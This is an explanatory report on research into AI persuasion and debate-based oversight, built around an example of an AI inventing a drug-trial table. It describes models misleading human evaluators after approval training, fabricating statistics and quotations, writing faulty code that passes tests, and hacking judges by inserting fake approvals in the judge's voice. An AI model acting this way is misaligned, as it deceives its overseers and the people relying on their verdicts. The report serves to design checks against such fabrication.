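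Newer models varied widely in how they changed belief. Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 23.2 points, and 41% of its supporting claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by only 16.1 points, though 89% of its supporting claims were false, so more falsehoods did not mean more persuasion. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

### Questions with a right answer

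A shift in average opinion doesn't translate directly into a rate of wrong verdicts. A judge who is 55% sure that the summary of the drug trial is false may change the verdict after a 13-point shift, but one who is 90% sure will not. Estimating that rate requires experiments in which people answer questions with known answers.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) partly addresses this question. The researchers asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI then labelled each statement true or false, with or without an explanation, and people could revise their rating. About half of the feedback was deceptive, which the researchers revealed only at the end.

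A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison was not preregistered, and the difference may be partly because honest feedback often agreed with what people already thought.

These results do little to help choose judges. People who did well on a test of resisting their first intuitive answer were not significantly better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Explanations that did not logically support their conclusion were less convincing, so training in logic might help. But it would not expose the invented table of hospital admissions, because the table does logically support the conclusion that the drug works.

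Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, came closer to a judge's situation. They paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions and banned web searches. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money by persuading them. The experimenters randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

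| Adviser | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. The AI therefore raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued against it. With an even mix of the two, accuracy would be about 69%, roughly the same as with no adviser. If people trusted the AI equally whatever its record, it would have to argue for the right answer more than about 55% of the time to improve on people working alone. This is a useful baseline for a protocol designer, though it comes from a test of an older model on short questions, with no source to consult.

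Quiz takers became a little more resistant with practice. Agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while agreement with its right answers did not fall significantly. People also followed Claude less after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer despite its arguments. A judge overseeing a more capable AI would have this experience less often, because it depends on already knowing the answer.

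It is harder to say what judges should watch for. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's advantage to emphatic words such as "completely" and "totally", but in the 2026 experiments on political opinions, the AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive.

### When training rewards approval

In all of these experiments, someone told the AI which side to argue or asked it for a false explanation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval could have a similar effect without such instructions. They used two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. For the passages, the rewards came from models that predicted human judgements. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because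 a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple ones.

The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to evaluate answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers saw the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to choose. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

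| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | All judgements that were wrong, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, but the models had barely become more accurate. In the first row, people choosing between two answers were wrong more often than if they had guessed. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

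Fabricated evidence was part of the reason. Before training, some of the evidence the models fabricated was nonsensical or irrelevant, but after training it was more convincing. In one case, the trained model invented statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the evaluator agreed with it because of the "statement and statistics". The trained models also selected misleading passages and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, their faulty code was harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

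The readers could have checked quotations against the passage, but this is difficult to do in three minutes when the passage is about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) long. These figures describe hurried judges, and more time might have reduced the errors. They also show why a protocol needs to give judges both access to a source and enough time to use it.

The models in this experiment are very old, and later work suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions that link human preference data to a model's tendency to agree with users uncritically. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), such agreement fell about tenfold in one model after new rounds of training and rose 3.6-fold in another. Neither result shows how often human judges were fooled, so a developer can't assume that newer training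 has solved the problem or made it worse. To find out, the developer would need to measure how often judges accept wrong answers before and after each round, using questions with known answers.

### How long the effect lasts

A lasting effect matters mainly for a judge's later verdicts on the same subject. Four experiments, including the robbery-video study by Chan and colleagues, give some idea of how long the effect lasts.

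| Experiment | What people judged | Evidence from the AI | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Details of a video | False details | One week | About 64% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | Mixed accuracy | One month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Almost all true | Two months | Undiminished |
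| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | Mixed accuracy | 5–10 months | About 14% |

In the last of these, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and only 2,782 people returned for it.

The political results may not apply closely to a judge. People keep hearing about immigration or taxes from other sources, which can return their opinions to what they were. A judge may hear nothing more about an obscure drug trial, so a false belief about it could last longer. But the judge may also care little about the drug and forget the case within days.

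In the conspiracy study, one conversation with an AI changed factual beliefs, and Nieman Lab quotes the researchers as writing that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". But anyone who looked up the AI's claims afterwards would have found that they were true, which could have strengthened the new belief. A judge who looked up the invented table would find that it was false. The result is therefore a better guide to how long a judge will remember good evidence than to how long fabricated evidence will mislead them.

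The video experiment did use false information, but it tested memory for what people had seen, and only a week later. The experiments that promoted conspiracy theories can't show how long uncorrected false beliefs last, because the researchers corrected the claims immediately afterwards for ethical reasons. None of these studies measured how long a wrong factual verdict lasts when it rests on invented evidence that no one has corrected.

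Until someone does, a designer should not rely on time to remove the effect. If the effect on a judge faded as it did for political opinions, more than a third would remain after a month. A judge who reviews several cases a week would meet related subjects long before then, and might also meet the same AI again. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

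## Choosing between one AI adviser and two opposing debaters

In the paid quiz, a single AI arguing for the wrong answer cut people's accuracy by about 15 points, with nobody there to contradict it. In a debate, an opponent can. In several experiments comparing the two protocols, people usually judged better with two debaters than with one adviser. But most of these experiments had rules or software that discouraged invented evidence, so the results apply more to slanted arguments than to fabrications such as an invented table.

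### Early results and the hidden text

In the first experiments with human judges, debate did not make the judges significantly more accurate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a single exchange of arguments in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, and a follow-up tested two turns. Michael and colleagues used the same collection of stories but let each debate run until the judge was ready to decide. Their judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debate had this advantage with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters.

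In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then found that AI debaters clearly improved judges' accuracy. People who could not see the story answered 60% of questions about it correctly without help and 88% with a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which fits the idea that the truth is easier to defend.

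*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges and also tested how well they answered questions without any AI help. Debate did better than consultancy. But on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat answering directly.

Much of this disagreement comes from whether the text is hidden from the judge. A judge who can't read the story starts close to guessing, so a debater who quotes from it supplies missing facts, and accuracy can rise even if the arguments add little. When the judge can see the whole problem, debate helps only if the arguments make the answer clearer. The drug trial resembles the hidden-text experiments because the judge has not read the report, whereas someone judging a disputed mathematical proof can see every line. The length of the debate probably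 matters too, since Parrish and colleagues also asked about long texts and found that one or two turns were not enough to help.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested model judges on code, logic and mathematics problems and found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Irving and Askell had suspected a similar threshold for people, but a designer can't determine where it lies from the threshold for models.

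### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

The early experiments used short stories, in which judges had no personal stake. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 with sceptical ones, and asked them to rate claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked every claim against scientific journal articles.

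Each judge gave a first answer and a confidence rating, then questioned either a single GPT-4o consultant or two opposing copies of GPT-4o over three rounds. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time. After removing poor-quality sessions, the researchers had 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
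|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |

Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller among sceptical judges because consultancy raised their accuracy but lowered that of mainstream judges. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. A test of whether the protocols affected the two groups differently was not significant (p = 0.13), so the pattern is uncertain and would be a weak basis for choosing judges by their beliefs.

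The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change and reports that debate outperformed a single adviser by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

Judges with mainstream beliefs also abandoned correct answers less often in debates, doing so in 8.6% of debate sessions compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates, although they were overconfident under both protocols.

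### How often a single adviser would have to be right

A developer whose model is usually right may wonder whether adding an opposing debater is worthwhile. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants, which allows a rough calculation. With their subgroups combined, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong.

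If an adviser is right a fraction *q* of the time, the judges' expected accuracy is 84*q* + 37(1 − *q*) percent. When *q* is about 0.70, this equals the 70% accuracy that judges reached with debate. Someone who only wants accurate verdicts, and whose adviser is right nine times out of ten, might do better without a debate. The calculation assumes that judges would trust a better adviser just as much as they trusted this one.

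The answer changes if the verdicts are used to train the model, because the training then depends on how much more often a right answer wins than a wrong one. In consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference of 21 points. In debate, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a difference of 40 points. On these figures, debate rewards right answers about twice as strongly as consultancy does, however often the model was right to begin with. But the figures come from GPT-4o, an old model that nobody had trained to persuade these judges.

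### Scientific claims with no source to read

In the most recent comparison with human judges, the debaters had no hidden text. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One question, about supersonic passenger aircraft, was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued from their own knowledge, each writing three turns of up to 100 words.

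The five experiments had 507 human participants in total. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. In the basic debate condition, each person chose a statement, read one debate about it and chose again.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two opposing debaters (p = 0.028). After consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%), but judges became more confident. Groups of judges who voted did somewhat better than single judges.

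The gain from debate is probably real, but its size is hard to judge. The debate group happened to start below 50% accuracy, and if some of its members were guessing, its accuracy would tend to drift back towards 50%. The percentages match groups of about 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges, which are small enough that the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues had far more sessions, so their study is stronger evidence that debate beats consultancy.

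In another condition, Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one question would help people answer a related question on the same topic. For example, someone might read the debate about 1970s policy and then judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, but their data don't establish this. The final figure was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), with a 95% interval from 49% to 67%. They also note that final accuracy was almost the same as in the ordinary debates, but the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the true difference could be large.

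This result matters because a carry-over effect could also spread errors, such as belief in the invented table, to a judge's later verdicts. The experiment does not show whether this happens.

Model judges were a poor guide to how people responded. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from debate and were more likely to be confused by it. Designers can use model judges to find faults in a protocol cheaply, but a protocol that works for models may not work for people, or vice versa.

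### When a debater argues manipulatively

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied how fairly the debaters argued, which none of those experiments did. It used short detective stories whose culprit is known. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers had often thought that person guilty. The judges had not read the story.

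Each debate had six turns. Both sides described the scene, then made their accusations, then replied to each other. The researchers first generated an ordinary version of each debate. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in a manipulative style, leaving the opponent's turns unchanged. Four stories, with four styles applied to either side in two variants each, gave 64 manipulated debates and four ordinary ones. The styles were:

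- anchoring, which repeats or places early information so that it dominates the judge's thinking
- fallacies, such as a straw man or a false choice between two options
- jargon that sounds expert but adds no substance
- verbosity, which makes the argument longer and adds another supporting reason

The 369 participants each read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty, earning a bonus if they were right. The manipulative styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied the styles equally to true and false accusations, so the shift measures the advantage of manipulation regardless of whether the accusation was true. Switching which side used manipulation would change the result by about twice as much, or 17 points.

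| Style | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single style had a significant effect, and the experiment found no evidence that any style worked better than the others, so a designer can't use these results to decide which style to ban. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but the longer speeches also contained an extra argument, which a judge might reasonably give some weight.

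Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. This selection probably makes the effect larger than it would be for manipulative arguments in general, so 8.6 points could be too high for a model merely told to use jargon. Training a debater on verdicts would also select for whatever moves the judge, but over many more attempts, so the figure could be too low for a model trained to win.

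Judges were also right only about half the time, little better than guessing, even though both debaters had the full story and an honest opponent could reply. The experiment had no consultancy group and did not ask for a verdict before the debate, so it can't show whether debate helped. Choosing an innocent suspect who looked suspicious presumably made the task hard. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but the judges who focused on it may simply have been more careful.

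### Who speaks first

Judges' accuracy varied even more with speaking order than with manipulation. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. If speaking order caused this gap, it could outweigh the whole benefit of having two debaters.

The design makes this uncertain. The debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the four stories and always spoke second in the other two. Comparing the two orders therefore also means comparing two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. The small p-value (below 0.001) reflects the number of judges, and adding judges doesn't make up for having only four stories.

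Other evidence suggests the opposite bias. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. In training experiments with a model judge, a critic that had the final turn learned to exploit it. Which speaker benefits may well depend on the judge and the debate format.

A debate protocol can guard against the possibility that the order of the arguments affects the verdict. Both debaters can write each turn without seeing the other's, and the designer can randomise whose text appears first. For important verdicts, two judges can read the same debate with the debaters' texts in opposite orders. If the judges disagree, the order may have affected their verdicts.

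### What the rules allowed debaters to invent

In most of these experiments, the rules would have forbidden the debater's 11% table or left it without the mark that showed a quotation was genuine.

| Experiment | Where debaters got their evidence | What limited fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A story hidden from the judge | Software marked verbatim quotations |
| Khan and colleagues | A story hidden from the judge | Software marked quotations that matched the text |
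| Rahman and colleagues | Reference articles | Instructions to cite sources, with deductions for misrepresenting evidence |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | A detective story hidden from the judge | Instructions not to invent facts or bring in outside evidence |
| Carro and colleagues | The model's own knowledge | No source text to check claims against |

Debaters in the first two experiments could make false statements in their own words, but they could not forge quotations. The judges who reached 84% and 88% accuracy therefore had some reliable evidence and knew which parts of each speech contained it.

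In the COVID-19 experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat winning as the main objective, "not absolute honesty", but also to expect to lose points for unsupported claims. Judges read arguments containing short highlighted phrases with a source address, but did not get the articles themselves. A debater could have attached an invented figure to a real article, and it would have looked to the judge like any other highlighted phrase. The researchers did not plant any invented figures, so the ten-point lead for debate can't show what would happen if one side used them.

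In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debaters on the false side had to follow a consistent but false account of the whole topic, such as one in which supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, so some of what they wrote must have been untrue. This is the closest of the human experiments to a test of fabrication, and it is mildly encouraging that judges' accuracy still rose. But the experiment compared debate with consultancy, so it did not isolate the effect of invented evidence. That would require comparing two versions of the same debate, one with a fabricated item and one without.

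The result would probably depend on whether the judge could open the source. If so, an invented table might be easier to rebut than a true but slanted one. If not, the honest debater would have to persuade the judge that the table does not exist, and could not prove this by quoting the source.

The human experiments are therefore good evidence for having an opponent who can put true but slanted evidence in context, but they don't justify relying on that opponent to expose fabrication, especially when the judge has nothing to check.

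### What debaters learn when a verdict is the reward

The debaters in the human experiments followed instructions and had not been trained on those judges' verdicts. *Judge hacking* means earning reward in training by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Researchers have studied it mainly with model judges, because training requires far more verdicts than people can give.

An early result favoured debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a single adviser produced no such gain.

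Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judges the outputs instead of a person. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but kept them out of training, so they could see when the judge's verdicts stopped tracking correctness.

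They compared three arrangements:

1. In the one-turn variant, a player called Alice solves the problem and the judge decides whether the answer is right. There is no opponent.
2. In the two-turn variant, a second player called Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides. If a share *r* of the judge's eight votes goes to Alice, Alice's reward is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*.
3. In the three-turn variant, Alice also gets to answer Bob's criticism.

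The same model plays both roles. Unlike a consultant in the human studies, Alice has no assigned answer and can choose to be right.

With one turn, Alice's reward kept rising while the solutions got worse. Alice learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, as if someone had already approved the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

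With two turns, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the modest two-point gain because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

A third turn made no difference with the ordinary judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's reliability held up best with three turns and worst with one. With three turns, its final accuracy almost matched what the ordinary judge had achieved with two. A right of reply seems most useful when the judge can't work out the answer alone, which is also when people most need help from a protocol.

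These results came only after Kenton and colleagues had limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and longer until Bob won on almost every problem, whether it was right or wrong. Penalties for exceeding limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players.

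Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, saw a similar failure in a smaller experiment. One model proposed solutions to mathematics problems, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged. The proposals became more accurate during training, and with the weaker judge they improved more than under consultancy. But the judge also rejected a growing number of correct solutions, because the critic learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed in the first that the solution was right, then attacked it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

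Debate can train the proposer to give better answers even while the judge's verdicts get worse. That may be acceptable if the developer wants only the improved proposer and will discard the verdicts, but not if someone will use the same judge to decide whether a particular answer is safe to act on. The main plots show a single training run per setting, so the exact pattern is uncertain. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critics for criticisms the proposer can show to be baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

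In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested debate without any training. They generated up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and kept the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, choosing from more solutions made the chosen solution more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Selecting better critics in the same way brought no statistically significant gain.

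A 2026 reworking of the pixel game from the original debate proposal suggests a different remedy, training the judge. When the judge never changed, its accuracy under consultancy fell as the AI got better at choosing pixels, while its accuracy under debate stayed level. When the judge learned from the evidence each protocol actually produced, consultancy did about as well as debate. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from protecting a judge that hasn't learned how the AI selects its evidence. Human judges can learn this too, though much more slowly. The game still didn't test fabricated evidence, because no one could alter a pixel.

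Fabrication did appear in the mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind. With the weakened judge and only two turns, Bob relied mostly on bluffing. It routinely invented direct quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and emphasised these claims in bold and capital letters. This easily swayed the judge. The reward for winning was enough to produce this behaviour, which the researchers had not asked for in Bob's ordinary instructions. One version of those instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions.

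The judge in that experiment was a deliberately handicapped model, so the result doesn't show how often a person would fall for an invented quotation. But the judge accepted Bob's false quotations even though the problem and Alice's full solution were in the same transcript. Giving a judge the original is not enough if the judge doesn't compare it with the debater's claims. Here, a program could have made the comparison before the judge read the transcript, by searching it for the text that Bob put in quotation marks.

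## Checking evidence before it reaches the judge

Searching a source for the words a debater has quoted is probably the easiest check a protocol can include. It catches the crudest fabrications, but not genuine quotes used misleadingly or quotes from forged sources. Other checks catch some of these, but each takes time, and most will sometimes reject good evidence.

### Matching quotations against the source

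Khan and colleagues describe a simple program that checked debaters' quotations against the story. Debaters put tags around any words they took from the story, and the program looked for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marked each tagged quotation as verified or unverified and did not check anything outside the tags. The instructions told judges to trust only verified quotations.

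Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on these quotations to decide. When the researchers gave model judges only arguments and no quotations, accuracy fell because the debater on the wrong side could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when judges saw only quotations. However, model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified. A protocol can avoid this by holding back an unmatched quotation until the debater corrects it.

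Rules for checking quotes from short stories may not work for a trial report. If a program deletes all punctuation, "1.8%" and "18%" become the same text, so a debater could move a decimal point and the program would still mark the quote as verified. A program for scientific evidence should leave numbers intact and match a whole table row and its column headings. It should also flag any figure it can't find, even outside quotation marks. Otherwise a debater could present the invented 11% table as ordinary argument, or as an image, and the program would never check it.

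Exact matching also can't detect a quotation cut in a misleading place. Suppose the trial report says, "We found no evidence that the drug kept patients out of hospital." A debater could quote only "the drug kept patients out of hospital," and the program would verify it. Showing the judge the surrounding paragraph would expose this. The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues learned to do something similar by hand. In feedback sessions, they recommended asking a consultant to extend particular quotations or to quote parts of the story it had not mentioned, even parts chosen at random.

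Selective quoting from across a whole document is harder to detect, because the quotations a judge sees can all be genuine. In 52% of the consultancies where those judges chose wrongly, they had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, compared with 74% in the later experiment by Khan and colleagues.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a related problem from their experiments with human debaters in the late 2010s and 2020. Their protocol examined one claim at a time, so a dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that together gave a false impression. They added a question to each round about which answer was better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater could then challenge the overall impression instead of looking for a false claim when there was none.

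Finally, the program can only compare a quotation with the source it has. If a debater supplies a forged copy of the trial report, the 11% table will match it. The designer therefore has to get the report from the journal or the trial's sponsor, not from a debater.

### Giving both sides the source

An opponent who has the same report can look for the invented table and tell the judge that it isn't there. Nobody has measured how often this would work, because the main experiments with hidden stories used software that prevented forged quotations from passing as real ones. Those experiments do show that honest debaters often overlook useful evidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, which used human debaters, this happened in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. In the later study with AI debaters, the figure was 67%. Searching for one suspicious table is easier than finding the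 best counterevidence in a whole story, so an opponent might overlook a fabrication less often.

Both sides also need the source early enough to use it. Critics of adversarial courts complain of "trial by ambush", in which lawyers keep evidence secret until the trial. A debater could do the same by producing a new document in its last turn. The protocol can require both sides to file every document before the opening statements and ban new evidence from the final turn. It can also let debaters report a missing table without counting the report toward their word limit, since a debater with 150 words may otherwise have to choose between exposing a fabrication and making its own case.

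Giving the judge the whole source instead of a debate would remove much of the benefit of debate, since the quotations in the debates between people revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. A sensible compromise is to let the judge open and search the report, and to link each quotation to its place in it. The links matter because judges who have the original don't always consult it, as with the model judge in the previous section that accepted invented quotations.

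### Refusing credit for what nobody can find

The protocol can also require the judge to disregard any claim about the report unless the debater says where to find it. The debater who showed the 11% table must then give a page number, and the judge or a program can open that page. Without this rule, the honest debater has to prove that the table does not exist.

Michael and colleagues mention a stricter rule for confusing debates, under which the judge decides for a side only if it has given positive proof of its answer. They point out that this would give up some of the power of the original design, in which a claim can count as true if a strong opponent fails to refute it. If every important claim needs its own proof, the judge has more to read and more questions will end without a verdict. For a summary that might affect patients, leaving the question undecided is better than deciding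 it wrongly, but a developer who needs thousands of verdicts for training may find the delay too long.

Some true claims can't be quoted from a source. According to Khan and colleagues, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong. They also expect stronger models to have knowledge that is hard to cite or verify. In the drug trial, an honest debater might argue that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit. The report may not include this point, but the judge can confirm it from the number of patients. The rule should therefore accept repeatable calculations as well as page references.

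It is less clear how severely to punish a debater who breaks the rule. The original debate proposal required the judge to vote against anyone caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this requirement because honest debaters also made false statements, usually by misreading the story, and in at least one debate an honest debater lied deliberately because it seemed likely to help. A debater who gives a wrong page number should probably lose only the evidence attached to it. The protocol can reserve an automatic loss for clearly invented evidence. Khan and colleagues had a suitable test for this, although they used it only for analysis. They counted a quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and had no measurable overlap with the story.

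### Cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to deal with ambiguity, not forgery. Suppose a debater falsely claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first part, or 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Either answer sounds reasonable, but the debater has counted 5 twice by changing what "between" means. The judge never sees both answers because the debate follows only one part of the argument.

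Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy in which the protocol saves a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which can't choose whichever meaning is convenient because it doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. The debater must either settle the details in advance, which gives the opponent a definite claim to attack, or risk contradicting itself in answers that the opponent can quote to the judge. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and that computer scientists believe is much larger.

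A copy of the debater that invented the 11% table would face questions about the page number, the number of patients in each group and how long the trial followed them. Two copies might give different answers if the debater had not yet made up these details, but if it had, all the copies could tell the same false story. Cross-examination can therefore expose a careless fabrication, but it can't replace checking the table against the report.

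Researchers have seldom tried cross-examination with people, because nobody can return a human debater to an earlier state of mind. One workaround is to pair debaters and have a teammate answer using only the notes made up to that earlier point. But two honest teammates may understand a sentence differently, and the judge could mistake the difference for a lie. UK AISI notes that more recent human experiments have left cross-examination out, and asks researchers to test whether they can reproduce its benefit. Returning to an earlier state is much easier with AI debaters, since a developer can restart a model from a saved transcript.

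Cross-examination does not solve what Barnes and Christiano call the *obfuscated argument* problem, in which a long argument contains an error that neither debater can find. Their simplest example concerns a huge number known not to be prime. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't say which without finding a factor. Questioning a copy of the dishonest debater doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know either. A single invented table is easier to deal with, since both debaters know where to look. A few altered records among many thousands could cause the same difficulty.

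### Judging after simulated consequences

In *RLHS* (Liang and colleagues, 2026), people rate an AI's advice only after seeing a simulation of what happens after someone follows it. Normally, people rate advice by predicting how well it would turn out, and persuasive advice can distort that prediction.

For the drug summary, the judge might see a simulation of 1,000 patients taking the drug and 1,000 taking a placebo. If the simulation used the real rates, about 180 patients on the drug and 190 on the placebo would go into hospital, and the judge would have reason to doubt the summary. If it used the invented table, the figures would be 110 and 190, and the judge would be more convinced than before.

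Liang and colleagues argue that the method can help even if the model under training simulates the outcomes itself. This is plausible when the model can predict the likely outcome and has no incentive to distort it. But if it learns that a favourable simulation leads to a favourable verdict, it has the same incentive to fabricate the simulation as it had to fabricate the table. An independent simulator with the genuine report would avoid this, but anyone with that report can check the table directly. Simulated consequences therefore seem more useful for advice, where the judge needs to know what will happen, than for disputes about what a document contains.

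### The invented table under each check

The table below shows the results of the five checks on the 11% table and on two variations. In the first variation, the debater has also forged the report around the table. In the second, the debater shows a genuine table that covers only patients under fifty, the one group in which the drug did well.

| Check | Invented table | Invented table in a forged report | Genuine table for patients under fifty |
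|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation matching | Caught, if the program flags every figure it can't find | Caught only if the designer obtained the real report | Passes |
| Opponent with the source | Probably caught, but the judge needs a way to confirm it | Caught if the opponent has the real report | The opponent can show the full results |
| No credit without a location | Caught when someone opens the page | Passes if the judge opens the forged copy | Passes |
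| Cross-examination | Caught only if the invented details conflict | Caught only if the invented details conflict | Can make the debater admit which patients it covers |
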